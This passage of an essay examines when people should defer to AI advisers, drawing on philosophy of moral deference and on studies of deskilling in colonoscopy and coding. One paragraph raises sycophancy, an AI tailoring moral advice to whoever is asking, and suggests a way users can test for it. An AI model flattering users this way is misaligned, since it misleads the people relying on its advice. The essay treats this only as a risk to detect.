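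Palmira's *Expert Deference About The Epistemic and Its Metaepistemological Significance* offers a way to reconcile some of these claims. The paper is about deference on what people know or may reasonably believe, but Palmira draws a parallel with moral deference. Deferring on such questions is unobjectionable when the adviser knows more of the relevant facts, has a concept the other person lacks, or is less biased. It looks suspicious when the two have the same information and abilities. In one of his examples, three people are in a room, and one of them mistakenly believes there are five. John asks Ann, who has seen exactly what he has, whether that belief amounts to knowledge. It is natural to wonder why he is asking her. According to Palmira, John wrongly treats Ann as an expert when she is no better placed than he is.

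If he is right, Sliwa's argument covers a large share of ordinary moral advice, and an AI may be well placed to give such advice. The AI gains nothing if the user keeps the £400, and it may be able to describe how people in the client's position usually feel. The main danger is sycophancy. The user could test for this by asking again in a new conversation as the client who overpaid. If the AI says the client should get the money back, but told the user they could keep it, its advice depends on who is asking.

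McGrath's problem is harder to solve. The audit that found the tax AI 95% reliable used questions whose answers others had settled. A moral audit could measure only how often the AI agreed with a chosen panel, and a panel of priests might score it very differently from a panel of philosophers. The user can still check the AI's factual claims and look for contradictions. But when both sides have all the facts and the question is, say, whether loyalty to a friend outweighs a duty to an employer, nobody has shown that the AI is the better judge, so the preemption view doesn't apply.

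Hills's argument implies that the user should ask the AI for reasons as well as a verdict, and act on the reasons they come to appreciate. If they have to act before they understand why they should return the money, returning it because the AI said so is still better than wrongly keeping it on their own judgment. Her argument shows that deferring is second best, though it may sometimes be the best option available.

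### When the adviser is gone

Lackey warns of "epistemic catastrophe" for people who come to reject an authority they had relied on. They will have missed both the evidence they passed up and the connections and inferences they would have made by thinking the subject over. Thinking matters even while a person defers, because it determines what they will believe if they stop deferring. Two people might both believe what the AI says about an expense, though one has reasoned well about it and the other badly. If both stop trusting the AI, the one who reasoned badly will return to a mistake.

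Lange claims that his version of the total-evidence view reduces the loss of expertise, because users have to stay alert for biases, new evidence and questions outside the AI's domain. He doesn't test this prediction about how people will behave. His rule may also protect the wrong skill, since somebody who follows it could become very good at noticing that a question concerns foreign currency while forgetting how to read the tax guidance. People keep a skill by practising it, which both views allow. A user who follows the preemption view but attempts ten questions a month before looking at the AI's answers will probably retain more than one who glances at every answer and adjusts their credence slightly.

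Evidence on whether AI erodes existing skills is limited and mixed. The best-known study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. After that, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used the system. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the change and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

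The size of this fall is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was observational, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the season, a change in the mix of patients or some other trend might explain the result. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, for instance, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

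Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
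|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after the AI's removal) |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after the AI's removal) |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. A small loss of skill is still possible, since some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have become less vigilant without it, an effect that could fade once the AI is removed permanently. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on a system that didn't help them.

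A loss of skill matters more the more often people have to work without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. A clinic that gained 8.1 points with the AI on and lost 6 points with it off would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used the AI in more than about 43% of examinations.

AI can also prevent people from acquiring a skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) describes a randomized trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assisted group did especially badly at diagnosing errors in code, a skill they would need to check an AI's work. The article also mentions a 2018 study of accountants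 who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they could no longer do several routine tasks.

### Recording one's own impression

A user can record what they would conclude from the evidence alone, separately from the belief they act on. The *Independent impression* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term as a belief formed without deferring to anyone, and contrasts it with an "all-things-considered" belief. The writer Gregory Lewis called the two "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". The tax user might record a 70% credence by their own lights that the item is deductible, and an 11% credence all things considered.

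The first figure should change only for reasons the user can see for themselves. If the AI's "no" makes them reread the guidance and they find an exception they had missed, they should revise both figures. If the AI's disagreement convinces them only that they must have misunderstood something, they should revise only the second figure.

Keeping a record of their own first answers helps users notice when they have caught up with the AI. They can see, for example, whether their accuracy has risen from 70% to 85% over a year. The record also gives them something to fall back on if the AI proves unreliable. The essay *Deferring* warns that people who forget why they believe something may go on deferring after their own knowledge has become good enough. It recommends that beginners "defer-but-question" by assuming that the expert is right but staying curious about why.

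The record is useful to other people too. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes two equally good doctors who reach opposite diagnoses and then compare notes. One suspends judgment out of modesty, and the other keeps to the original diagnosis. A patient who hears only their final opinions will think the second doctor's diagnosis is more likely, although the evidence is evenly balanced. Similarly, a friend who has deferred to the AI can still tell the user what they thought before asking it.

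Independent impressions can make a group more accurate than its best member. If one member of a five-person team is right 90% of the time, the others are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 93% of the time. But if the tax AI, which is right 95% of the time, voted with four users who were each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right only 90% of the time. The users' impressions would still be worth recording, but a simple vote shouldn't decide the answer.

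Writing down an answer first also has a drawback, because people tend to defend an answer once they have one, as many did in the advice experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. A user can guard against this by deciding, before seeing the AI's answer, what would justify overruling it.
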